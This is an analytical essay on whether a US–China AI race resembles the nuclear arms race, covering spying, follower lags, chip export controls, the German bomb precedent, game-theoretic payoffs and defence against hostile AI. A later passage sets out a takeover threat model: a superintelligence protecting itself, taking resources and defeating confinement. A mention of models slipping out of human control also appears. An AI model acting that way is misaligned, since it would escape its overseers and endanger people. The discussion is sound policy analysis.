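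Ideas also leak, even from projects that guard them closely. Soviet agents obtained perhaps 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb. In September 1941 one of them sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret report on its feasibility, about when American scientists saw the findings. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Americans published an official account of the project. They later cut a sentence from the second edition because it revealed a problem that can stall a reactor, but Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and noticed the cut. Ord reports that spying is often estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. He infers that an AI project with the security of Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years of each breakthrough, and would have almost no lead in which to make its system safe.

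Ord acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it had unusual help from communist sympathisers. He still guesses that spying will work well, and suggests that people who believe technology should be open might help in a similar way. But his conclusion about the lead is too hasty. American secrets leaked within two years, yet the United States kept its monopoly for four because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. A stolen idea shortens a lead only if the thief can use it, which in AI depends mostly on compute. A company with plenty of chips could begin testing a stolen training method within days, while a company without them might have to wait years.

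Some developers can build AI without access to anyone else's secrets. When news of nuclear fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each worked out within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. Many more people work on AI now than worked on fission then. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns leading. Cutting off one of the Chinese developers would still leave the others working.

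### How many months behind the followers are

To measure the gap, testers usually find an older leading model that performs as well as the new follower, and count the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. According to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. These are the main measurements from 2026:

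| Measured by | Follower | Skills tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | about 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | about 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models since January | Overall | 4 on average |
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | about 8 |

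All the named followers are Chinese and open-weight, so the gaps in the table apply to both groups. The most recent gap is six to seven months.

It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025, so by July the followers seemed to be catching up. But in April two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI has seen, and the institute warned that its results did not show whether open models would match them. The British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may be up to nine months behind.

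These numbers are imprecise. On Epoch AI's index of overall ability, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, about where OpenAI's models had been four or five months earlier. But the uncertainty range ran from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little. The measurements also cover only models that outsiders can test. A company may use a new model internally for some time before releasing it, so the real gap between the leading laboratories and their followers is probably larger.

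But even if these lags were doubled, they would be far shorter than the nuclear ones. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, and a one-year lag would still be only a quarter of that.

### Chips as a counterpart to fissile material

Advanced chips are the ingredient of AI that could most plausibly be controlled the way fissile material is. Their supply depends on TSMC and ASML and is more concentrated than the supply of uranium ever was, and one American company, Nvidia, dominates their design. The AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls this dominance temporary because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up. That is probably right in the long run, but the tacit knowledge that chipmaking requires could hold them back for years.

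Chips are also easy to count, at least in principle, since they are separate objects and can carry serial numbers. But nobody can say how many would be too many. The IAEA's 25 kilograms come from the physics of a chain reaction, which doesn't change. The number of chips needed for a particular capability keeps falling as algorithms improve, so a limit that was sensible at first would soon be too high.

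Civilian use is a bigger problem. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, which cannot explode, so inspectors can tell it from bomb fuel by measuring its enrichment. They cannot tell by measuring a chip whether its owner will use it to recommend shoes or to train a system that attacks power grids, so officials have to judge the user instead.

A developer doesn't need to possess the chips it uses. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad. A government without uranium cannot use another country's over the internet.

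Both nuclear material and AI chips can be smuggled. A smuggler could carry enough plutonium for a bomb in a suitcase, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of chips, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. This should make the largest AI projects harder to supply illegally. Even so, AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and a company can add smuggled chips to those it has obtained legally.

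Better methods have also made nuclear weapons harder to control. Wartime engineers gave up on centrifuges for enriching uranium, but small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got them to work after the war. According to Ord, centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as other methods, and the improvements that made them practical were fairly minor. They made a secret plant smaller and cheaper, and Pakistan used them to develop its bomb. Centrifuges did not change the amount of uranium a bomb needed, whereas better training algorithms and distillation reduce the amount of the controlled ingredient needed to build an AI.

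### American chip controls in November 2026

The Trump administration tightened its chip export controls on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, as AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will divert them to China. American companies that run data centres in those countries are exempt. Overseas data centres that rent a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China have 90 days to get an American licence, or they may lose access to future chips. The rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

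It replaces a broader Biden administration rule that the Commerce Department had said in early 2025 it would not enforce. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is one of the businesses under scrutiny, and says it complies with the law. According to Bessent, four agencies wanted to put it on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department, which had the final say, did not. Trump described the dispute as one between people who want to be friendly with China and people who want "a blowup". The nuclear superpowers also broke their own rules to help friendly countries and protect trade, but they had no industry that earned billions from selling plutonium, as the US now has with AI chips.

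The new rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, because the department thinks they pose less of a threat. The department is trying to separate civilian from dangerous use by looking at the customer, which may not work well. Alibaba is an online retailer that also develops some of China's best AI models, so much depends on how officials interpret the exemption.

The controls could still slow Chinese developers down. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects that to become twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a twelve-month interval, its newest model would be six months old on average, rather than three. If each new model were still as close to the leaders when released, the cut-off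 would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, and more if the company's research suffered too, as seems likely. A delay of months would be a substantial gain for the leaders, but control of fissile material has kept some countries from getting the bomb for decades.

### The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology

AI Frontiers argues that applying the nuclear non-proliferation model to AI is a mistake. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the technology's most important use in world politics is as a weapon, whereas AI has uses almost everywhere, most of them commercial. The nuclear regime works as an export cartel, which is effective only if its members control an ingredient that nobody else can get, and AI has no such ingredient. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, but the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so keeping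 the best chips from a rival achieves little if a downloaded model is good enough for most military and criminal purposes. The commentary favors extending existing institutions, such as the bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications.

Defenders of controls can reply that the controls could cover only the largest training runs, or particular dangerous capabilities such as designing pathogens or breaking into networks, and leave nearly all other AI alone. The NPT likewise does not ban nuclear technology in general, and it promises its members help with power stations.

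The case for controlling only the largest training runs is fairly strong. Few companies can afford them, and they depend on the most concentrated part of the chip supply. They would also probably produce the first superintelligence. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, though it considers the idea ambiguous and unproven. Its objection is therefore weakest for the systems that matter most to the case for a friendly AGI. However, controls on large runs delay a capability only until smaller runs can produce it.

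Controlling particular capabilities is harder because models acquire them together. Allison and Herzog observe that companies push their models to master all of mathematics, coding and science because that brings in more revenue, so a model built for spreadsheets or drug discovery also gains some competence in the geometry of explosives. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and ban users, but neither protection is reliable once a developer has released the weights. Capability controls would therefore have to limit what developers may release, and to apply in China as well as the United States.

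In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. This makes it harder to defend AI Frontiers' June 2025 claim that AI is "not a weapon at all".

### What a friendly system could do with a lead of months

Suppose a responsible laboratory builds a friendly system and its rivals are six months behind. AISI regards such a gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. But defenders can lose that time while fixes wait to be installed. In the Firefox case, they had found the flaws and written the fixes, and an attacker could still have used a trailing developer's model to strike before the fixes were installed. A friendly system that finds every weakness in a country's networks in one week helps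 little if hospitals and water companies take a year to install the fixes.

Advocates of building first can object that today's gaps between leading developers and their followers come from companies that sell access to their best models. A laboratory that kept its system private would prevent both distillation and open release, and its lead might widen if the system sped up its own research. This is possible, but the laboratory would give up much revenue, and secrecy would not protect it against spies or independent discovery. The argument for building first therefore depends heavily on an intelligence explosion. Without one, the builders of a friendly system would have to win again with each generation against rivals who only needed to stay close.

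The followers include people whom no government controls. Only states have built nuclear weapons, so treaties and threats between states could deal with most of the danger. But a criminal gang can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 as easily as an army can. A threat against Beijing would not deter the gang, and an American lead in AI would not remove its copy of the model. Beijing has some influence over what such groups get in future, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models and the government could order those companies to stop releasing them. Washington therefore has a reason to bargain with China even if it worries mainly about criminals.

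## Whether rival governments would build it anyway

The second premise of the argument for a friendly AGI is that rival governments will build powerful AI whatever anyone else does. Bargaining with China is worthwhile only if China's decisions depend partly on what the United States does, and the premise implies that they do not. Many of the scientists behind the American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first, but it did not.

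### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilard, the physicist who campaigned to keep fission research secret, had fled Germany in 1933. He knew how good German physicists were and expected them to realize that uranium might be used to make a bomb. In July 1939 he and Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to explain the danger to Albert Einstein, who told them he had not even thought of it. Einstein then signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated August 2.

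Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, warned that a single bomb, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the whole port. He had only weak evidence that Germany was interested in the military use of uranium. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked with the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium research. But the suspicion was correct. German physicists had told their government about the military uses of fission in April 1939, and the army took over the research as the war began.

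Roosevelt set up a committee, which approved $6,000 for experiments. The full American effort began only in 1942, after British scientists calculated that a bomb might need less than ten kilograms of uranium-235 instead of tons of uranium.

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the summer of 1942. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) quotes a memo written that June by Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, Compton wrote, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme, but assumed that its physicists were as capable as his own and had reached the same conclusions. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but adds that it served Compton's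 aim of speeding up the American work.

In early 1942 the German army decided that fission would not affect the war and gave up control of the research. German officials expected a bomb to take an immense effort and thought it very unlikely that the Americans would manage it either. Each side wrongly assumed that the other judged the problem as it did.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Its agents could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, far too easily, and they saw no sign of the industry needed to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not accept this as final while any evidence pointed the other way. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress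 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

In November 1944 the Alsos team, which followed the advancing Allied armies to search for German nuclear research, captured papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons (U.S. Army, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). According to Wellerstein, Goudsmit was less sure at the time, and Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies had seized Germany's nuclear materials and scientists the following spring.

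Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He had been uneasy since March 1944, when he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Once it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Wellerstein says he was the only scientist at the laboratory to do so. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common reason was that they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

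The United States began its atomic bomb project to deter a German bomb, but the first test took place on July 16, 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered. The next day, in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), Szilard and 69 colleagues said they had feared a German atomic attack, against which the only defence might have been a counterattack with the same weapons, and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They opposed using the bomb on Japan unless the government first published the terms of surrender and Japan refused them. Three weeks later the United States bombed Hiroshima, although Japan had no atomic bomb.

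### What the German precedent shows about AI

The physicists' fear was reasonable but mistaken. Germany had discovered fission, had excellent scientists and had started first. Nobody in Washington could have known in 1942 that the German army had lost interest. But a rival's ability to build a weapon does not show that it has decided to, and Compton had evidence only of Germany's ability.

The decision to build the bomb is defensible even in hindsight. If Hitler alone had acquired it, the result would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified a large effort. This argument is convincing for 1942, but by 1944 it had become a way to ignore good news, since Groves could always point to some remaining doubt. As Wellerstein puts it, the possibility of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify nearly anything. The argument is also weaker for AI, because an unnecessary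 race could cause a catastrophe if the builders lost control of what they made.

The other lesson is that the Manhattan Project continued after its original reason was gone. By the time the German threat disappeared, the project had tens of thousands of workers, a nearly finished bomb and two new purposes, Japan and the Soviet Union. People building AI clearly also have reasons to continue that don't depend on a rival. Researchers at AI companies are curious about what the next model will do and have careers to protect, and many believe that their work will save lives. Their employers also earn money from each new model, whereas the Manhattan Project earned none. If a government launched an AGI project out of fear of China and then learned that China had no such project, it would probably find other reasons to carry on.

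It may also be harder to find out whether a rival is building a superintelligence than it was to find out whether Germany was building a bomb. The Allies could look for large factories, and Goudsmit's team tested river water for the radioactivity that a reactor would release. Satellites can see a large data centre, but training a superintelligence there would not release radioactivity, and the building would look much like one that served an online shop. On the other hand, the United States is not at war with China, as it was with Germany, and American officials can talk to Chinese officials and read what Chinese laboratories publish.

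### What China appears to want

China intends to be a leading AI power. In 2017 its government set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2024 the state and its banks put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third round of a fund for the domestic chip industry. A 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and the armed forces have since worked on AI for drones, intelligence analysis and command. Some Chinese companies have higher ambitions. DeepSeek's founder has long said the company's aim is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described a path to artificial superintelligence.

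This is good evidence that China will go on developing more capable AI, but weaker evidence that its government is racing to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts a state as racing only if getting AGI first is the main motive for its AI policy. A government could spend just as heavily because it wanted productive factories, better drones and independence from American suppliers. The chip fund fits this explanation well, because any country that had lost access to the best foreign chips would want to make its own, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

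In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Rendall's two co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had written in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight. A government would be unlikely to let a company release its best model openly if it expected that model to bring it world domination.

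Both papers rely on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies how people talk about the AI race. He found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and concentration of resources pointed to a race for AGI. He concluded that the story of China being in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Since the papers share authors and draw on his work, the three sources should count as one body of evidence.

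Some of that evidence can also be read another way. A company that is behind has commercial reasons to give its models away, since this wins users and puts pressure on the leaders' prices. It might stop once it took the lead. The American chip rules of November 2026 have also tightened technology controls since Rendall and colleagues wrote.

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. The essay describes signs that the most advanced models are already slipping out of human control, and treats an intelligence explosion as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no outlet of such authority in China had used stronger language about the danger. The essay does not set policy, and American laboratories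 have issued similar warnings while continuing to build AI. It may also be meant partly for foreign readers, ahead of negotiations. Still, by publishing it, the party has at least made the danger a respectable subject for its own officials.

None of this rules out a secret programme. But such a programme would need an enormous number of advanced chips to build superintelligence, and China is short of them. If the Chinese government were collecting chips for one, it would probably not leave Moonshot, one of the country's best developers, so dependent on computing power rented abroad.

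The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the second premise. China will very probably keep building more capable AI for as long as the United States does. It is much less certain that China would try to reach superintelligence if the United States held back, particularly since Chinese developers have learned so much from American models.

### How preparing for a race can start one

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give their orders the highest priority with suppliers. The name is an odd choice for a programme justified by a rival's progress, because Germany had already dropped out of the race for a bomb during most of the original Manhattan Project.

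The proposal was part of a longer change in American thinking. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo writes that officials and researchers at first worried that anyone might misuse advanced AI. Around 2021 and 2022, their worry narrowed to China, an authoritarian state that might gain some unspecified advantage if it reached AGI first. American policy then aimed both to help domestic companies pursue AGI and to slow China down.

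Political scientists call the danger in such policies the security dilemma. One state takes steps to make itself safer. Its rival cannot tell whether the steps are defensive, so it prepares for the worst. The first state sees those preparations and concludes that it was right to be afraid. Both end up less safe and poorer, even if neither ever wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the effect is strongest when weapons for attack look the same as those for defence.

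AI fits that condition closely. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. American chip controls may already have set off one round of the cycle. Washington restricted exports partly because it feared what China would do with the chips, Beijing put more money into making its own, and American officials can now cite that spending as a sign of Chinese ambition.

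Secrecy can encourage a rival to build the same weapon. The Americans stopped publishing their research on fission to keep it from Germany. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer printed papers on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that an AGI race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the United States races, it changes China's incentives and may also convince Chinese leaders that mutual restraint was never possible. Rendall and colleagues think some Americans believe the race story, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation and more public money. They resemble Compton in 1942, who knew more about the subject than the officials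 he advised and wanted a larger budget. Such a motive is a reason to ask for evidence about the rival's intentions, but it does not make the warning false.

The security dilemma is also a limited explanation because it describes states that mainly want to be safe. If Beijing is determined to dominate, American restraint would give it an opportunity and reassure nobody. Advocates of racing usually hold this view of China and their critics usually do not, so much of the dispute is about the Chinese leadership's aims. The public evidence on those aims is too thin to settle the question.

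Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes a more unusual case for speed in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers. She argues that the main danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows who is close, and that getting through it faster could make relations between the powers more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that unbridled competition invites disaster. The German case supports part of Kreps's argument, because uncertainty about Germany's progress drove the Manhattan Project for years. But captured documents, materials and scientists ended that uncertainty by the spring of 1945, shortly before the Americans had a bomb to test. Information about a rival can therefore end an ambiguous period without anyone having to finish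 the race.

### The race as a game

Game theory helps show how much each government's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians devised at RAND in 1950. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. If the AI race has this structure, the second premise is nearly right, because each government will race even if it expects its rival to hold back.

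*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, analyzes when rival countries would race to build AGI. In its model, two countries simultaneously choose between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of reaching AGI first. A country that speeds up alone improves its chance. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If either country speeds up, both lose c because of the added danger.

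Suppose that speeding up alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Its expected gain is then 0.3 × (A − B), which is 24 if A is 100 and B is 20. When c is below 24, each country speeds up whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 24, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better to be careful too. But a country that expects its rival to speed up still does better to speed up, because it will bear the cost c either way. This is what economists call a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries are careful and one in which both speed up, and both countries prefer the first.

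The gap between first and second place therefore matters a great deal. If a follower can match the leader within months, B is close to A and there is little to gain by racing. If an intelligence explosion would let the leader dominate everyone else, the gap is enormous and only an extreme danger could outweigh it. The model also favors the second premise by assuming that one of the two countries will certainly develop AGI, so restraint can only mean building it carefully, not choosing not to build it.

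A simpler example, with invented payoffs, shows how the risk of catastrophe changes the choice. The numbers are what one state gets:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | −2 |
| State races | 5 | 1 |

Without any risk of catastrophe, racing is always best, since it gives a state 5 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than −2 if its rival races. If any race, whether by one side or both, ends in catastrophe with probability p, and a catastrophe gives each side −20, then racing against a restrained rival has an expected value of 5(1 − p) − 20p, or 5 − 25p. This falls below 3 once p is above 8%, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back should then hold back as well.

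If the rival races, racing is the better choice unless catastrophe is certain. Its expected value is 1 − 21p, compared with −2 − 18p for holding back, a difference of 3 − 3p. When the risk is above 8%, mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on how confident each government is that the other will hold back. Verification is one possible source of that confidence.

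The example also shows how much assurance a state needs. At a 10% risk, holding back gains it 0.5 if the rival holds back too, but costs it 2.7 if the rival races. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance of the rival's restraint is above 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 0.5), or 84%. The requirement falls quickly as the danger grows:

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Payoff from racing against a restrained rival | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
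|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.75 | No level is enough |
| 10% | 2.5 | 84% |
| 20% | 0 | 44% |
| 30% | −2.5 | 28% |

These results depend most on how bad it is to be left behind and on whether a second racer adds to the danger. If being left behind means domination by the rival, worth −15 instead of −2, then at a 10% risk a government must be 97% confident that its rival will hold back, up from 84%. A government that believes the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage will therefore be very hard to reassure. But a second racer may also increase the risk, for example because each cuts more corners when the other is close behind. If one racer brings a 10% risk and two bring more than 23%, holding back is better even against a rival that races.

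Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing with their own payoff tables. They start from the racers' view, in which mutual restraint pays 3, racing alone 4, being left behind 0 and a mutual race 2. They cut the value of a mutual race to 1 because it could cause catastrophes, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a lead might not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly correct, but only because racing now ties with restraint against a restrained rival. Racing still does better against a rival that races, so a government with the slightest doubt about its rival would race. To make restraint clearly better, they need the catastrophe risk to reduce the value of racing alone too. They acknowledge that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which would have this effect, but they leave it out of the tables.

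Real governments make these choices repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI, and each can punish the other for speeding up by doing the same. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely in any one round and being careful brings higher returns in the meantime. If the benefit of coming first outweighs the shared danger, restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to seek an agreement early. Punishment also requires each side to notice when the other has sped up.

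Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND. In his basic game between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's best choice is to sabotage the other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, and so do surprise weapons from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation can become possible when he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. The two RAND studies differ on whether repetition helps, but in both, a shared danger can give rivals a reason to cooperate.

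Both studies treat the United States and China as single players, although private companies build most of the AI. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could have competed with today's leaders, but the more competitors there are, the harder it is to be sure that all of them will hold back. If five serious competitors would each hold back with a probability of 95%, independently, the chance that all five do is 77%. In the example with a 10% risk, a 77% chance would not be enough. For mutual restraint to work, governments would therefore also have to control the companies in their own countries.

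It would also require both governments to take the danger seriously. If Beijing believed that a race carried a 20% risk of catastrophe and Washington put it at 3%, Washington would race, and Beijing's best reply would be to race too. The *Qiushi* essay matters because it suggests that the Chinese estimate may be rising. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration, by contrast, has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. American advocates of racing usually ask what could assure them about China, but on this evidence Chinese officials have at least as much reason to want assurance about the United States.

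## Whether defence against a hostile AI needs an AI of equal power

If mutual restraint fails and a rival builds a hostile AI, other countries will need protection from it. The argument for a friendly AGI depends mainly on its fourth premise, that only an AI of comparable power can provide that protection. Countries threatened by nuclear weapons built their own, but only to deter an attack, whereas an AI might be able to block one.

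### Missile defence

The superpowers did try to block nuclear attacks. In 1975 the United States opened Safeguard, a missile-defence base in North Dakota whose interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and Congress voted to close it the same year. The current American system, which dates from 2004, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. It is meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, and could not cope with Russia's arsenal.

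Suppose an enemy launches 1,000 warheads and the defence has a 95% chance of destroying each one. About fifty would get through, and each could wreck a city. To have even a 50% chance of stopping them all, the defence would need about a 99.93% chance of destroying each warhead. An attacker can also respond to a better defence by adding warheads or cheap decoys, while each interceptor works only once. Rendall and colleagues report a worry that advanced AI could let missile defences stop every warhead, but they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

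Software defenders have an advantage that missile defenders lack. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, every attack that relies on that flaw fails, no matter how many hackers try.

### Four ways to counter a hostile system

A country can try to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI, block its attacks, limit the damage it does, or dominate its owner. Only domination clearly requires an AI of equal or greater power.

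| Way to counter a hostile AI | Nuclear counterpart | Examples for AI | AI required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent its creation | Inspections, the bombing of Iraq's reactor | Chip controls, treaties, sabotage | None |
| Block its attacks | Missile defence | Fixing software, detecting intruders | Often narrower AI, sometimes comparable AI |
| Limit the damage | Shelters, emergency stocks | Offline backups, manual controls, protective masks | Mostly none |
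| Dominate its owner | The American monopoly of 1945–49, which Washington never used this way | A decisive strategic advantage | Probably superintelligence |

Prevention requires inspectors, export officials or saboteurs, and its main obstacles are political. It comes too late for a system that already exists, especially one whose weights have leaked.

Limiting the damage mostly takes ordinary equipment and practice. A hospital that keeps offline backups of its records and can run its wards on paper for a week is hard to blackmail, however clever the attacker is. Its staff don't need to know how the attacker got in. Many organisations lack these measures because they cost money every year and seem wasteful until something goes wrong.

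Deterrence is not on the list because a threat of retaliation blocks nothing if the owner attacks anyway.

### The argument that confinement only buys time

The best-known case for a friendly AI predates today's language models. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) gave two reasons to think that machines might overtake people suddenly. The first was a "computing overhang", in which computing power becomes cheap long before anyone works out the software for general intelligence, so its inventors can immediately run an enormous number of copies. The second was that an AI as good as people at designing AI might set off an intelligence explosion. Almost any goal would give such a system a reason to protect itself and to acquire resources, including those people live on, and people would be no more able to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with us.

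One precaution is to confine the system, for example by keeping it off the internet. Muehlhauser and Bostrom thought confinement useful as an extra precaution while a team was developing a safe AI, but they argued that nobody should be confident it would work, because it would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. They added that even perfect confinement might only delay the danger. If one team had built and confined such a system, other teams would probably be close behind, and some might be less careful. Governments would see how much power the technology offered and might reward speed over safety.

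They were right about the followers, since the best Chinese models now trail the leading American ones by months. But if a responsible team builds a friendly AI, other teams are just as close behind, and one of them may build a hostile system. A friendly AI is therefore a lasting defence only if it can defeat later hostile systems or stop anyone from building them.

Defeating hostile AIs as they appear might not be enough. Suppose ten new ones appeared every year and the friendly AI had a 99% chance of stopping each. Its chance of stopping all of them for ten years would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. A stronger version of the argument therefore holds that the first friendly system must stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Some AI researchers call this a pivotal act.

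The objection is that this would itself be an act of domination. The owner of the friendly system would have to monitor every large data centre in the world and shut down any whose operators disobeyed, including some in countries with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy. China would see an American system with this task as a hostile AI, because it would obey a hostile government. If Chinese leaders expected such a system, they would have a strong reason to build their own first or to attack the American project while they still could.

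Supporters can reply that the system would need to forbid only the building of dangerous superintelligence, leaving countries free in every other respect, and that even an unwelcome world policeman would be better than extinction. This is a serious reply, but it assumes that the owner would resist using the same power for anything else, that the system would stay friendly, and that nobody could police the ban by ordinary means. An agreement to inspect data centres and limit chips would aim at the same result without requiring anyone to build a superintelligence first.

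After the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell similarly argued that the United States should use its monopoly on the bomb, and if necessary the threat of war, to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. The United States never tried this. It had only about 13 bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. The owner of a superintelligence might have more leverage, because it could copy a program much faster than the Americans could make plutonium. But it would face rivals that already had nuclear weapons, which Stalin did not have in 1947.

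### How the offence-defence balance changes

Whether a country can block a hostile AI's attacks depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance can change as both sides invest more, even if neither gains on the other.

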